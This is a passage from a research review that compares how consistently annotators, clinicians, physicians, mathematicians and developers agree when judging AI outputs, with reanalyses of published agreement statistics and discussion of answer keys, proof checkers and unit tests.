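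Several of the preference studies above leave out harm comparisons. The HelpSteer3 team filtered out unsafe prompts and responses, and de Langis and colleagues used only Anthropic's helpfulness data because participants in a pilot found the helpfulness instructions more intuitive. Bai and colleagues included harm comparisons, as did Dsouza and Kovatchev, but both studies' agreement rates combine them with helpfulness comparisons.

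### Is agreement on harm lower?

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports agreement on both preference and harm labels. Its annotators read 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools). They chose the better response in each pair and marked whether each response leaked information and whether it omitted something. They agreed on 78.1% of preferences (kappa 0.606) and 78.4% of leak labels (kappa 0.558).

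On this evidence, annotators agree on harm about as often as on preference, or slightly less after correcting for chance. Extending this to harm in general would be unwise, because a leak of private information is a fairly concrete harm that annotators can look for in the text. The preference labels are also a poor stand-in for helpfulness, because a response is presumably worse if it leaks someone's private details.

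Raw agreement on the omission labels was similar, at 75.8%, but kappa was only 0.120. *PrivacyAlign* attributes the low kappa mostly to the label's rarity, since annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something. Rarity does lower kappa, but annotators also seldom confirmed each other's omission marks. The published figures imply that when one annotator marked an omission, a second did so only about 27% of the time, compared with at least 75% for leaks. When one annotator saw no omission, the second agreed about 86% of the time. The majority's omission labels matched the researchers' reference labels better than the kappa would suggest, so combining several annotators recovered some of what single annotators missed.

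Other safety figures are hard to interpret because unsafe cases are rare. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) had expert evaluators assess AI-written counselling dialogues, and they agreed about safety in 91% of sessions. The paper gives no alpha for safety because so few sessions were unsafe. If two experts each flagged 4.5% of sessions as unsafe, but never the same ones, they would still agree on 91%. They would also agree on 91% if they both flagged the same further 5% of sessions, and each would then have confirmed about half of the other's flags. The published rate does not distinguish between these cases.

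### Clearly bad, middling and good responses

People may agree more about terrible responses than about decent ones, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices less accurately when it scored both responses highly. This could happen if people find it harder to rank two good responses than to reject a bad one. It could also happen if the model's training data included few excellent responses, or if two high-scoring responses tend to be close in quality.

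The reading data from de Langis and colleagues are consistent with this. Crowdworkers skipped more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose, especially toward the end, perhaps because they often recognised the worse response before finishing it. Skipping did not noticeably reduce agreement. Pairs of annotators who agreed had moused over 58% of the words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed.

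This evidence concerns choices between two responses. When annotators must instead find a fault in a single response, as with the omissions in *PrivacyAlign*, they may agree far more about the responses that seem fine than about those that don't. People can probably tell a bad response from a good one fairly reliably when they see both, and still miss the same fault when they read the bad one alone.

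### The published figures together

The table lists the main results by year. Values in parentheses are estimated from the raw rates, assuming equally popular options. Weighted kappas are not comparable with the others.

| Study | Year | Task | Whose labels | Ties | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary study | 2020 | Compare summaries | Researchers | – | 73 ± 4% | (0.46) |
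| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Rank 4 to 9 responses | Training labelers | – | 72.6 ± 1.5% | (0.45) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | Rank responses | Held-out labelers | – | 77.3 ± 1.3% | (0.55) |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | Pick the more helpful or more harmful reply | Researchers and crowdworkers | Weakest preferences left out | about 63% | (0.26) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2023 | Compare answers to an opening question | Mostly graduate students | Included; left out | 63%; 81% | (0.44; 0.62) |
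| Zheng and colleagues | 2023 | Compare answers to a follow-up question | Mostly graduate students | Included; left out | 67%; 82% | (0.51; 0.64) |
| *Chatbot Arena* | 2024 | Compare answers | Visitors and experts | – | 73–83% | – |
| *HelpSteer2* | 2024 | Rate helpfulness | Hired annotators | Not applicable | – | 0.465 weighted; 0.706 after review |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Compare responses on a six-point scale | Hired annotators | Not allowed | – | 0.489 weighted; 0.843 after filtering |
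| *Diverging Preferences*, on MultiPref | 2025 | Compare responses | Hired annotators | – | – | 0.268 weighted |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | Compare Anthropic's responses | Graduate students | Strict; lenient | 59%; 81% | 0.40 weighted |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3 | 2025 | Compare responses on a six-point scale | Hired annotators | Not allowed | – | 0.890 weighted, after filtering |
| de Langis and colleagues | 2025 | Pick the more helpful of Anthropic's responses | Crowdworkers | Not allowed | (62%) | 0.25 (alpha) |
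| *PrivacyAlign* | 2026 | Compare agents' responses | Annotators | – | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 2026 | Mark leaks | Annotators | Not applicable | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 2026 | Mark omissions | Annotators | Not applicable | 75.8% | 0.120 |
| *Graph2Counsel* | 2026 | Judge the safety of counselling sessions | Experts | Not applicable | 91% | – |

Agreement shows no clear trend over time. The unfiltered results from 2025 are no higher than those from 2022, and the 2026 agreement rate on preferences in *PrivacyAlign* is close to that of OpenAI's held-out labelers. Because the tasks and models have changed so much, we can't tell from these results whether annotators have become more or less consistent.

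### Datasets without a second opinion

Many preference labels come from only one person per item, so nobody can calculate an agreement rate. Zhang and colleagues note that this is true of Anthropic's published data and of PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with AI models. PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, includes only aggregated labels, so outside researchers cannot see where individual annotators differed.

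The 63% agreement rate comes from about 320 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers labelled again, about 0.2% of the roughly 169,000 in the dataset. If that rate holds for the rest, a second person would reverse more than a third of the labels, but someone training a reward model on the data can't tell which ones.

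## Do experts agree more than crowdworkers?

There is only weak evidence that specialists agree more than crowdworkers, as they should if crowdworkers disagree because they know too little or take too little care. Professionals who judge AI work in their own field mostly agree 70–80% of the time, which is within the range for crowdworkers. Some clinicians have agreed more often, and one group of psychiatrists agreed much less often. These comparisons are loose, because specialists usually judge harder material than crowdworkers do.

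Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups judge the same 209 pairs of responses. The first group were highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, whom Yan and colleagues call experts, though their expertise was in annotation. The second were people hired from the general public. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other did not. When Yan and colleagues looked only at pairs with a preference, the rates were 77% and 6.5%, which don't add up to 100%, so some ties evidently remained. Where both groups had a preference, they agreed about 92% of the time.

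Agreement between trained annotators and the public doesn't show whether trained annotators agree more among themselves. The trained annotators may have made fewer mistakes. On 85 examples, picked mainly because the two groups had disagreed, GPT-4 matched the trained annotators 64% of the time and the public 44%. But GPT-4 could also have matched the trained annotators more often because it shared their tastes.

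### Professionals judging their own kind of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineering and property sales. Experienced workers from each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The average comparison took over an hour. Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, close to the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors judging everyday responses.

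The GDPval figure is slightly higher than a strict count would give. A grader's score is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is one minus the difference between two scores, so a tie against a preference earns half credit instead of none. Patwardhan and colleagues do not correct for chance because, they say, the usual coefficients suit ordered scores less well, but weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle such scores. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, 70.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42.

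Graders agreed more about weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues say is because those models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's. Chance may also contribute. If the professional's work wins 85% of the time, two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree on 74.5% of comparisons.

### Three psychiatrists

Agreement was lowest in mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers invented the users' messages, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on other examples. Working alone, they then scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing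 which model had written it.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
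| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all eight factors fall below 0.40. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556.

The averages suggest that the negative alpha for boundaries arose because some psychiatrists scored consistently lower than others. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Alpha treats a constant gap between raters as disagreement. If each of three raters gave every response a single score, and the three scores differed, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no rater had ranked any response above another. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean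 that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low, but the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, which doesn't fit that reading.

On boundaries, ratings differed from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings by about 0.77 points on average. If each psychiatrist had given every response their own average score, that difference would have been 0.69, so nearly all of the disagreement about boundaries came from some psychiatrists being stricter overall than others. The same calculation for active listening gives only 0.14.

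Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that each had a coherent clinical outlook. A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it could not. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. C stressed cultural context and the many things an AI cannot know about its user. C gave a high score for boundaries only when the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

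This is a real difference of opinion about what an AI should say, but the rubric made it look larger. The rubric gives a 2 to a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 to one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. A response that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description, so A and C could agree completely on what it contained and still score it two points apart.

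The printed rubric defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues treat C's high harm scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. If the scores follow the rubric, C thought the responses were safer than the other two psychiatrists did, and B thought they were the most dangerous. C may well have found the responses harmless but inadequate, which is also a coherent outlook, though different from the one the paper describes.

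### Suicide and the limits of the psychiatrist study

In Jafari and colleagues' data, disagreement was slightly greater on responses about hallucinations than on those about suicide or self-harm. Ratings differed from the mean by an average of 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicide and 0.566 for self-harm. ADHD had the lowest average, at 0.461. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. The most dangerous subjects are near the top, but the gap between suicide and ADHD is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

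The study had only three raters, one for each outlook, so it can't show whether psychiatrists in general divide into these groups or just differ from person to person. All three trained in the United States. They rated single replies to invented messages, and said in the interviews that the right reply depends on facts about the user that the text did not give. The interviews came after the ratings and covered why scores had differed, which can lead people to give principled reasons for choices they made more loosely.

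Nobody rated the same response twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from careless slips. Slips would largely have cancelled out over 360 responses, which makes this less of a problem for the gap between the psychiatrists' average ratings on boundaries. It is more of a problem for factors such as active listening, where their averages were close and most of the disagreement was about particular responses. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, and worry that it would produce conformity instead of independent judgment.

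### Clinicians who agreed more

Other clinicians have agreed much more about a similar subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six licensed clinicians assessed 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three clinicians read each conversation and judged five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. All three clinicians agreed on about 75% of judgments, and any two of them agreed 83% of the time.

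The rubric probably accounts for much of the difference. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, which determined the ratings. Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI, but under the rubric this counts as suboptimal and unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians can apply that rule whether or not they agree with it. The conversations also varied more in quality. Of the clinicians' ratings, 31% were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm", whereas the psychiatrists' harm scores were mostly near the safe end of the scale.

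Working conditions also favoured agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and had intensive training and feedback between batches. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared employer may have inflated agreement. Even so, in 27.5% of the disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm", partly because a single item on the form can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

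OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports agreement between these extremes. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If they had judged half of the responses desirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

Agreement can vary as much between questions as between groups of experts, so a single agreement rate for "mental health experts" would hide the variation. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same emotional-support responses. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing the user, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsing what the user said, though the small sample left wide margins of error. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), the four raters had an alpha of 0.76 on the stage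 of recognition a model had reached, 0.35 on emotional support and 0.17 on a flag for referrals.

### A much larger group of physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models answer medical questions. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then say whether the response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the original paper's finding that physicians agree with each other 55–75% of the time. It reanalyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion.

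In the reanalysis, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so they agreed on 77.5%. That is above the published range, which suggests that the range measures something other than raw agreement. The published range closely matches the 0.57 to 0.73 that Borgohain and Mariathas give for macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally even when one is much more common.

Here "met" is much more common, at 77% of judgments. Chance agreement is therefore 64.6%, and kappa is about 0.36, lower than the 0.45 for OpenAI's contractors.

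Borgohain and Mariathas then ask what accounts for the variation in the labels. They score "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and divide the variance into three parts:

- 2.4% comes from physicians, some of whom say "met" more readily than others;
- 15.8% comes from criteria, some of which responses meet more often than others;
- 81.8% is the residual, which neither of these explains.

The residual, which they describe as case-level noise, includes differences between cases that all physicians recognise, because their model has no separate term for those differences. If one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the labels vary even when every physician agrees about both, and that variation ends up in the residual. The residual could therefore be over 80% even if the physicians never disagreed, so it isn't a measure of disagreement.

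The kappa roughly indicates how much of the residual is disagreement. For labels like these, it is approximately the share of variance that two physicians have in common, which is 36% here. Criteria account for about 16 percentage points of this, and differences between cases account for the other 20 or so. That leaves about 60 points of the residual as disagreement. Only about 4% of all the variance due to disagreement comes from some physicians being more lenient overall.

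### Missing information and medical uncertainty

A separate panel of physicians had sorted some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases when the prompt contained no uncertainty. They disagreed on 28.0% when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous (odds ratio 2.55, compared with no uncertainty), and on 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself (odds ratio 1.01).

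Physicians who don't know the answer to a medical question can still agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. But when facts about the patient are missing, physicians may fill them in differently. Psychiatrist B described filling in missing facts, and one physician said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response and may imagine different people.

The result does not prove that adding the missing facts would halve disagreement. Physicians disagreed most (30%) on the group of criteria about seeking context, and these criteria may have applied more often to prompts with missing information. The type of uncertainty also explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Medical specialty and response length explain even less, so it is still mostly unknown why physicians split on one case and not another.

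### Do experts have stable outlooks?

Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists differed in stable, personal ways, while Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity made almost no difference. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2.4% covers only general leniency across all cases. Psychiatrist C would barely have stood out by that measure, averaging 3.64 over all eight factors compared with B's 3.76, even though C scored boundaries 1.4 points lower than B and harm about 0.8 points higher.

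Borgohain and Mariathas also tried a model that allowed each physician a personal standard for each criterion. This halved the share of variance due to criteria and left the residual unchanged, which implies that about 8% of the variance came from such standards, over three times the share due to general leniency. Together, personal standards and general leniency would account for roughly a sixth of the disagreement, which is noticeable but still far from the psychiatrists' results on boundaries.

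The type of question probably explains part of the remaining disagreement. People can apply different standards when they rate a broad quality on a five-point scale, and a yes-or-no criterion leaves less room for that. If Jafari and colleagues had asked whether each response said that it came from an AI, A and C would probably have agreed almost every time.

The number of raters also matters. One unusual psychiatrist out of three can dominate the results. A few of the 186 HealthBench physicians may have outlooks as distinctive as C's, but they would have little effect on the overall figures. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

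### How well doctors agree about patients

Doctors also disagree on ordinary diagnoses that don't involve AI, so their level of agreement is a fairer baseline than perfect agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, where cells look abnormal without being clearly cancerous. Radiologists disagree on roughly 30–40% of readings. In trials of the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, kappa was above 0.60 for some conditions but only 0.28 for major depression.

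By this standard, physicians' agreement about AI responses is unremarkable. HealthBench's kappa of 0.36 is a little higher than the figure for depression, and the psychiatrists' ICC for active listening, 0.295, is about the same as that figure. The comparison is rough because the coefficients and tasks differ. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another study of medical AI, which is not much higher than HealthBench's kappa. They call it substantially higher than their own 2.4%, but HealthBench's kappa is the closer equivalent because the 2.4% measures differences in leniency rather than agreement.

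The biopsy results also show that experts can disagree this much without having different values. Pathologists are trying to identify what is on a slide, and on borderline slides they still matched less than half the time. Some of this disagreement cannot come from lasting differences in training or outlook, because pathologists who saw the same atypia slide twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

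## Is agreement on mathematics and code higher, and why?

People judging mathematics agree far more often than preference annotators when they compare a final answer with a known one, and noticeably more often when they decide whether a whole proof is correct. When they identify what is wrong with a proof, they agree no more often than preference annotators. Agreement seems to depend less on the subject than on whether people can check their judgment against something other than their own opinion, such as an answer key or a program's output.

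### Marking an answer against a key

Marking short answers requires the least judgment. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) checked the reliability of their automatic grader by having two team members mark 400 AI answers by hand against the dataset's reference answers. The automatic grader had marked half of these answers as incorrect, so two people marking at random would have agreed about 50% of the time. The two annotators disagreed on only 10 of the 400, for a kappa of 0.95.

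In a study by Chauhan and colleagues, annotators marked 80 answers from each of five datasets. They disagreed once on each of the two mathematics sets (kappa 0.97), twice on a reading-comprehension set (0.95) and six times on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions (0.85). They never disagreed on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Chauhan and colleagues write that agreement was highest on mathematics, where correctness is unambiguous, but it was higher on SimpleQA. They attribute the disagreements on HotpotQA to ambiguous reference answers. Checking a date against an answer key is much like checking a sum, and nothing in these results suggests that mathematics is special, though six disagreements in 80 are too few to say much about general knowledge.

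Even in mathematics, it takes work to find questions that can be marked against an answer key. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote many olympiad problems so that each had one short answer. One problem asked for every integer with a certain property, and the answer was "all powers of 2 and all odd numbers". The new version asks how many such integers there are from 2 to 2000, and the answer is 1009. On the finished set, an automatic grader gave the same mark as human experts on 791 of 800 solutions. Similar rewriting would not give the tenant's question about a deposit a single correct reply.

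### Judging a whole proof

A correct answer can come from a bad argument. Luong and colleagues describe a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function *g*, taking all real values, for which *g*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) + 20*x*. OpenAI's o3 model tried only straight lines, found *g*(*x*) = 5*x*, and declared it the only solution. This is correct, but nothing in the argument rules out other functions, so a competition would give the proof few points or none. Anyone with the answer key can mark the answer, but a grader marking the proof has to notice that a step is missing.

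Experts are fairly consistent when they judge whether a proof is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs had two independent judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. From this, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, using the same formula that turns 72.6% agreement on preferences into 84% accuracy. Across the whole corpus, 43% of proofs were correct. If that share also held for the proofs marked twice, chance agreement was 51% and kappa was about 0.80, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's contractors.

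The conditions favoured agreement. The judges helped to write the instructions, tried them out on about 300 proofs, and could decline proofs they found too convoluted, which probably removed some of the proofs they were most likely to disagree on. For much of the project they saw an AI-written list of possible flaws in each proof. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the lists did not make the judges agree more with the AI model's verdicts. But two judges who relied on the same list could still have missed the same error, and the 5% estimate assumes that they made mistakes independently.

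Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and clearer instructions would not have prevented them. Such a dispute should end when someone points to the faulty line, whereas pointing to a line in a reply to the tenant would not settle how much detail the tenant needs.

Graders have more discretion when they award partial credit than when they only judge a proof right or wrong. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts used a marking scheme to mark the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratically weighted kappa was 0.76, compared with 0.489 for the raw labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 preference data. This comparison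 overstates the experts' advantage because the researchers chose a target mark for each solution at random, so quality varied widely, which raises kappa. Two AI replies to the same request are often much closer in quality.

Luong and colleagues explain that marks differ because graders have to decide whether a proof justifies each claim in enough detail, which is partly subjective. In one of their examples, a solution relied on a lemma that was false as written because it left out a condition. With the condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the solution worked. The human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7, while an automatic grader marked all of it wrong. Two mathematicians could agree about what the lemma lacked and still disagree about how many points to take off.

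### The same graders on different questions

Comparing mathematicians with crowdworkers changes the people, the material and the question at once. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a controlled comparison, because its graders answered several questions about each solution. The benchmark has 77 research-level problems, and the mathematician who wrote a problem normally grades the AI solutions to it. To test reliability, the researchers had more than one person grade solutions to 43 problems, which produced 144 pairs of gradings.

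| What the graders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result was correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the solution showed understanding of the problem | 81.5% |
| Whether it made useful progress | 75.9% |
| Whether it cited invented facts | 74.4% |
| Whether it contained a conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Whether it contained a calculation error | 70.4% |
| Whether it showed mathematical insight | 68.9% |
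| Whether its logic was incorrect | 66.7% |

Agreement on the end result is similar to the rate in the Open Proof Corpus. Agreement on logic and insight is within the usual range for preference labels, about 60% to 80%.

Correcting for chance probably widens the gap. Even if only a fifth of the end results had been correct, kappa for that question would still be 0.80. Raw agreement on the kinds of error, however, may be mostly chance. In the full benchmark, graders found logical errors in as many as 40% of one model's solutions, but every other kind of error in well under 20%. Two graders who each marked an error at random in 15% to 18% of solutions would agree on about 70% to 75% of them, roughly as often as the actual graders did for invented facts, conceptual errors and calculation errors. For incorrect logic, kappa would be about 0.31 if each grader marked 40% of solutions. Schmitt and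 colleagues don't publish how often graders used each label in the reliability test, so these kappas are only rough guides.

The graders also scored overall progress from 0 to 3. The paper's main text reports about 90% agreement on this score, but it counts scores within one point of each other as agreement. Two people choosing scores at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. The graders gave exactly the same score in 56.2% of cases.

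The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The second graders knew the problems less well than the authors did, and sometimes marked a solution wrong because they did not know a theorem it cited was real. This would lower agreement on logic more than agreement on the end result. Graders could also mark the end result "not applicable" when nobody knew the right answer, so the 93.7% probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. Missing knowledge explains the disagreement about insight less well, because the instructions describe insight as creative problem-solving or a novel approach, and a reference solution does not show how creative a different solution is.

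### Reading code and running it

People can often check code by running a test instead of reading it. In *CoSQA+*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024) paired real web searches for Python code with functions from public repositories and asked whether each function did what the searcher wanted. Three experienced developers each wrote test programs for 1,000 pairs, ran them, and then labelled the pairs. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, compared with 0.60 among developers who labelled pairs without tests.

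Gong and colleagues do not say whether the same people worked under both conditions, so differences in skill could explain part of the gap. Time could also explain part of it, because developers spent 34 minutes on a pair when they wrote tests and 8 minutes when they did not. With that much more time, people would probably agree more often even without tests.

The developers who ran tests still disagreed on some pairs, perhaps because some searches were ambiguous. One searcher typed "text removing illegal charcater in python", where an illegal character could mean one not allowed in file names, one outside the basic English character set, or part of a terminal control code. Gong and colleagues show eight functions that each fit some reading of the request. Tests can prove that a function removes a certain kind of character, but they can't establish whether the searcher wanted that kind removed.

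*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often developers' judgments of code are right, whereas *CoSQA+* measures how often developers agree. Three developers compared each pair of programs, and the majority decided which was correct, faster or more secure. The researchers checked these decisions against test results, processor instruction counts or the output of a security scanner. With half credit for ties, accuracy was 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for speed and 59.7% for security.

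| Which program is | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| faster | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| more secure | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The low score for security is almost entirely due to ties. When the developers chose a program, they were right 87% of the time. But on nearly three-quarters of pairs they saw no difference, although the scanner had found a vulnerability in only one of the two programs. None of them reported low confidence. Working without the scanner, they mostly missed a difference that it could find in moments.

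Most AI judges also predict people's preferences better when they can see the results of running the code. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a version of Chatbot Arena in which visitors can run both programs before they vote. They argue that people cannot judge code reliably without running it, and cite older studies in which readers often misjudged whether a program was correct. They then asked 15 AI models to predict the visitors' votes, first from the code alone and then with screenshots and output. Thirteen models improved. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two models from one family did worse by about 8 and 11 points, perhaps because they handled the images badly.

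The best model matched only 66.2% of votes when choosing among three options. Many of the programs were websites or games. Running two websites shows whether they work, but if both work, a visitor may still prefer one for its looks.

### What a proof checker settles

Both people and AI models can overlook the same gap in a proof. Schmitt and colleagues saw different models independently take the same invalid shortcut, and a user could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. A proof checker removes this danger for the steps of a proof.

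Lean is a widely used proof checker. A mathematician or an AI model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the theorem's own assumptions or something already proved. The kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, so an author cannot fill the gap with "clearly" or "by a well-known result".

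Two runs on the same file cannot reach opposite verdicts, because the kernel applies the same rules to the same text, and those rules leave no room for judgment about how much detail is enough. A run may stop early if the computer runs out of memory, but then it gives no verdict. Perfect agreement between two runs is not evidence of accuracy in the way that 90.4% agreement between two judges is, because a fault in the kernel would affect both runs, while the judges could have made different mistakes. Mathematicians trust the kernel because it is small enough for experts to inspect.

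A checker catches a slip such as a wrong sign if it breaks a step of the proof. If the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Other mismatches are harder to see. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author has declared both as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. Someone who forgets this convention can state and prove a theorem that looks like the intended one but means something else. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them and the checker will accept the proof.

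People therefore still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. This is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof of thousands. But the kernel can't check this match, so a mathematician who carelessly misreads the statement will get a reliable check of the wrong claim.

### When the test is wrong

Most software has tests instead of proofs. A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the tester expects. If the program does not depend on chance, the time or a network, everyone who runs the test should get the same result. A program can still pass every test and fail on an input that nobody tried.

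The tester also has to decide what the program should do. One search in *CoSQA+* asked how to check whether a folder exists and create it if it doesn't. The candidate function took the path of a file and created the folders above it. The AI system that Gong and colleagues built to label their dataset wrote a test that gave the function the path "test_folder/sub_folder" and checked that both folders existed afterwards. The function treated "sub_folder" as a file name and created only "test_folder", so the test failed and the system labelled the function as not matching the search. Anyone who repeated the test would get the same result, but a searcher who was about to save a file might have found the function suitable.

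Gong and colleagues examined a small sample of cases where their system's labels differed from the experts'. They attributed 30% to ambiguous searches, 20% to tests that checked the wrong thing, and another 30% to mistakes by the human annotators, some of whom had matched keywords without noticing that the function did something else.

Tests can also reject good work. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, AI models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and tests determine whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of problems that its models often failed, and more than half had tests that rejected working solutions, for instance by requiring details that the task description never mentioned. The share for the whole benchmark should be lower, because models are more likely to fail problems with faulty tests. These faults remained even though software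 developers had screened the benchmark for unfair tests when OpenAI created it.

### Is it the subject or the procedure?

Agreement may be higher in mathematics and code because mathematicians and programmers are better trained than most annotators, or have clearer concepts to work with. *CoSQA+* allows a test of this explanation because it varied the labelling procedure while keeping the same AI model, DeepSeek-V3, and the same 1,000 pairs. When the model only read the code, it matched the experts' labels on 88.3% of pairs. It matched 85.2% with an initial screening step and tests that it wrote but did not run, and 85.3% when asked to predict what the tests would show. When the system ran the tests and repaired those that failed to start, agreement rose to 93.9%.

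The model's training and knowledge of Python were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the improvement. Writing tests did not help until the system had real results. However, the experts had also used tests to produce the reference labels, which favours any system that does the same.

Programmers also stop agreeing more than other annotators when no test can settle the question. Liu and colleagues asked three developers which of two programs they would use for each of 309 tasks. The researchers dropped ties and pairs on which the developers' preferences conflicted, which left 145 pairs. If the developers had been unanimous on those 145 and split two to one on the rest, any two of them would have agreed about 65% of the time. The true rate is uncertain because the dropped pairs include ties, but 65% would be ordinary for preference labels on everyday requests. Liu and colleagues note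 that the two programs sometimes had different strengths, so either choice was reasonable.

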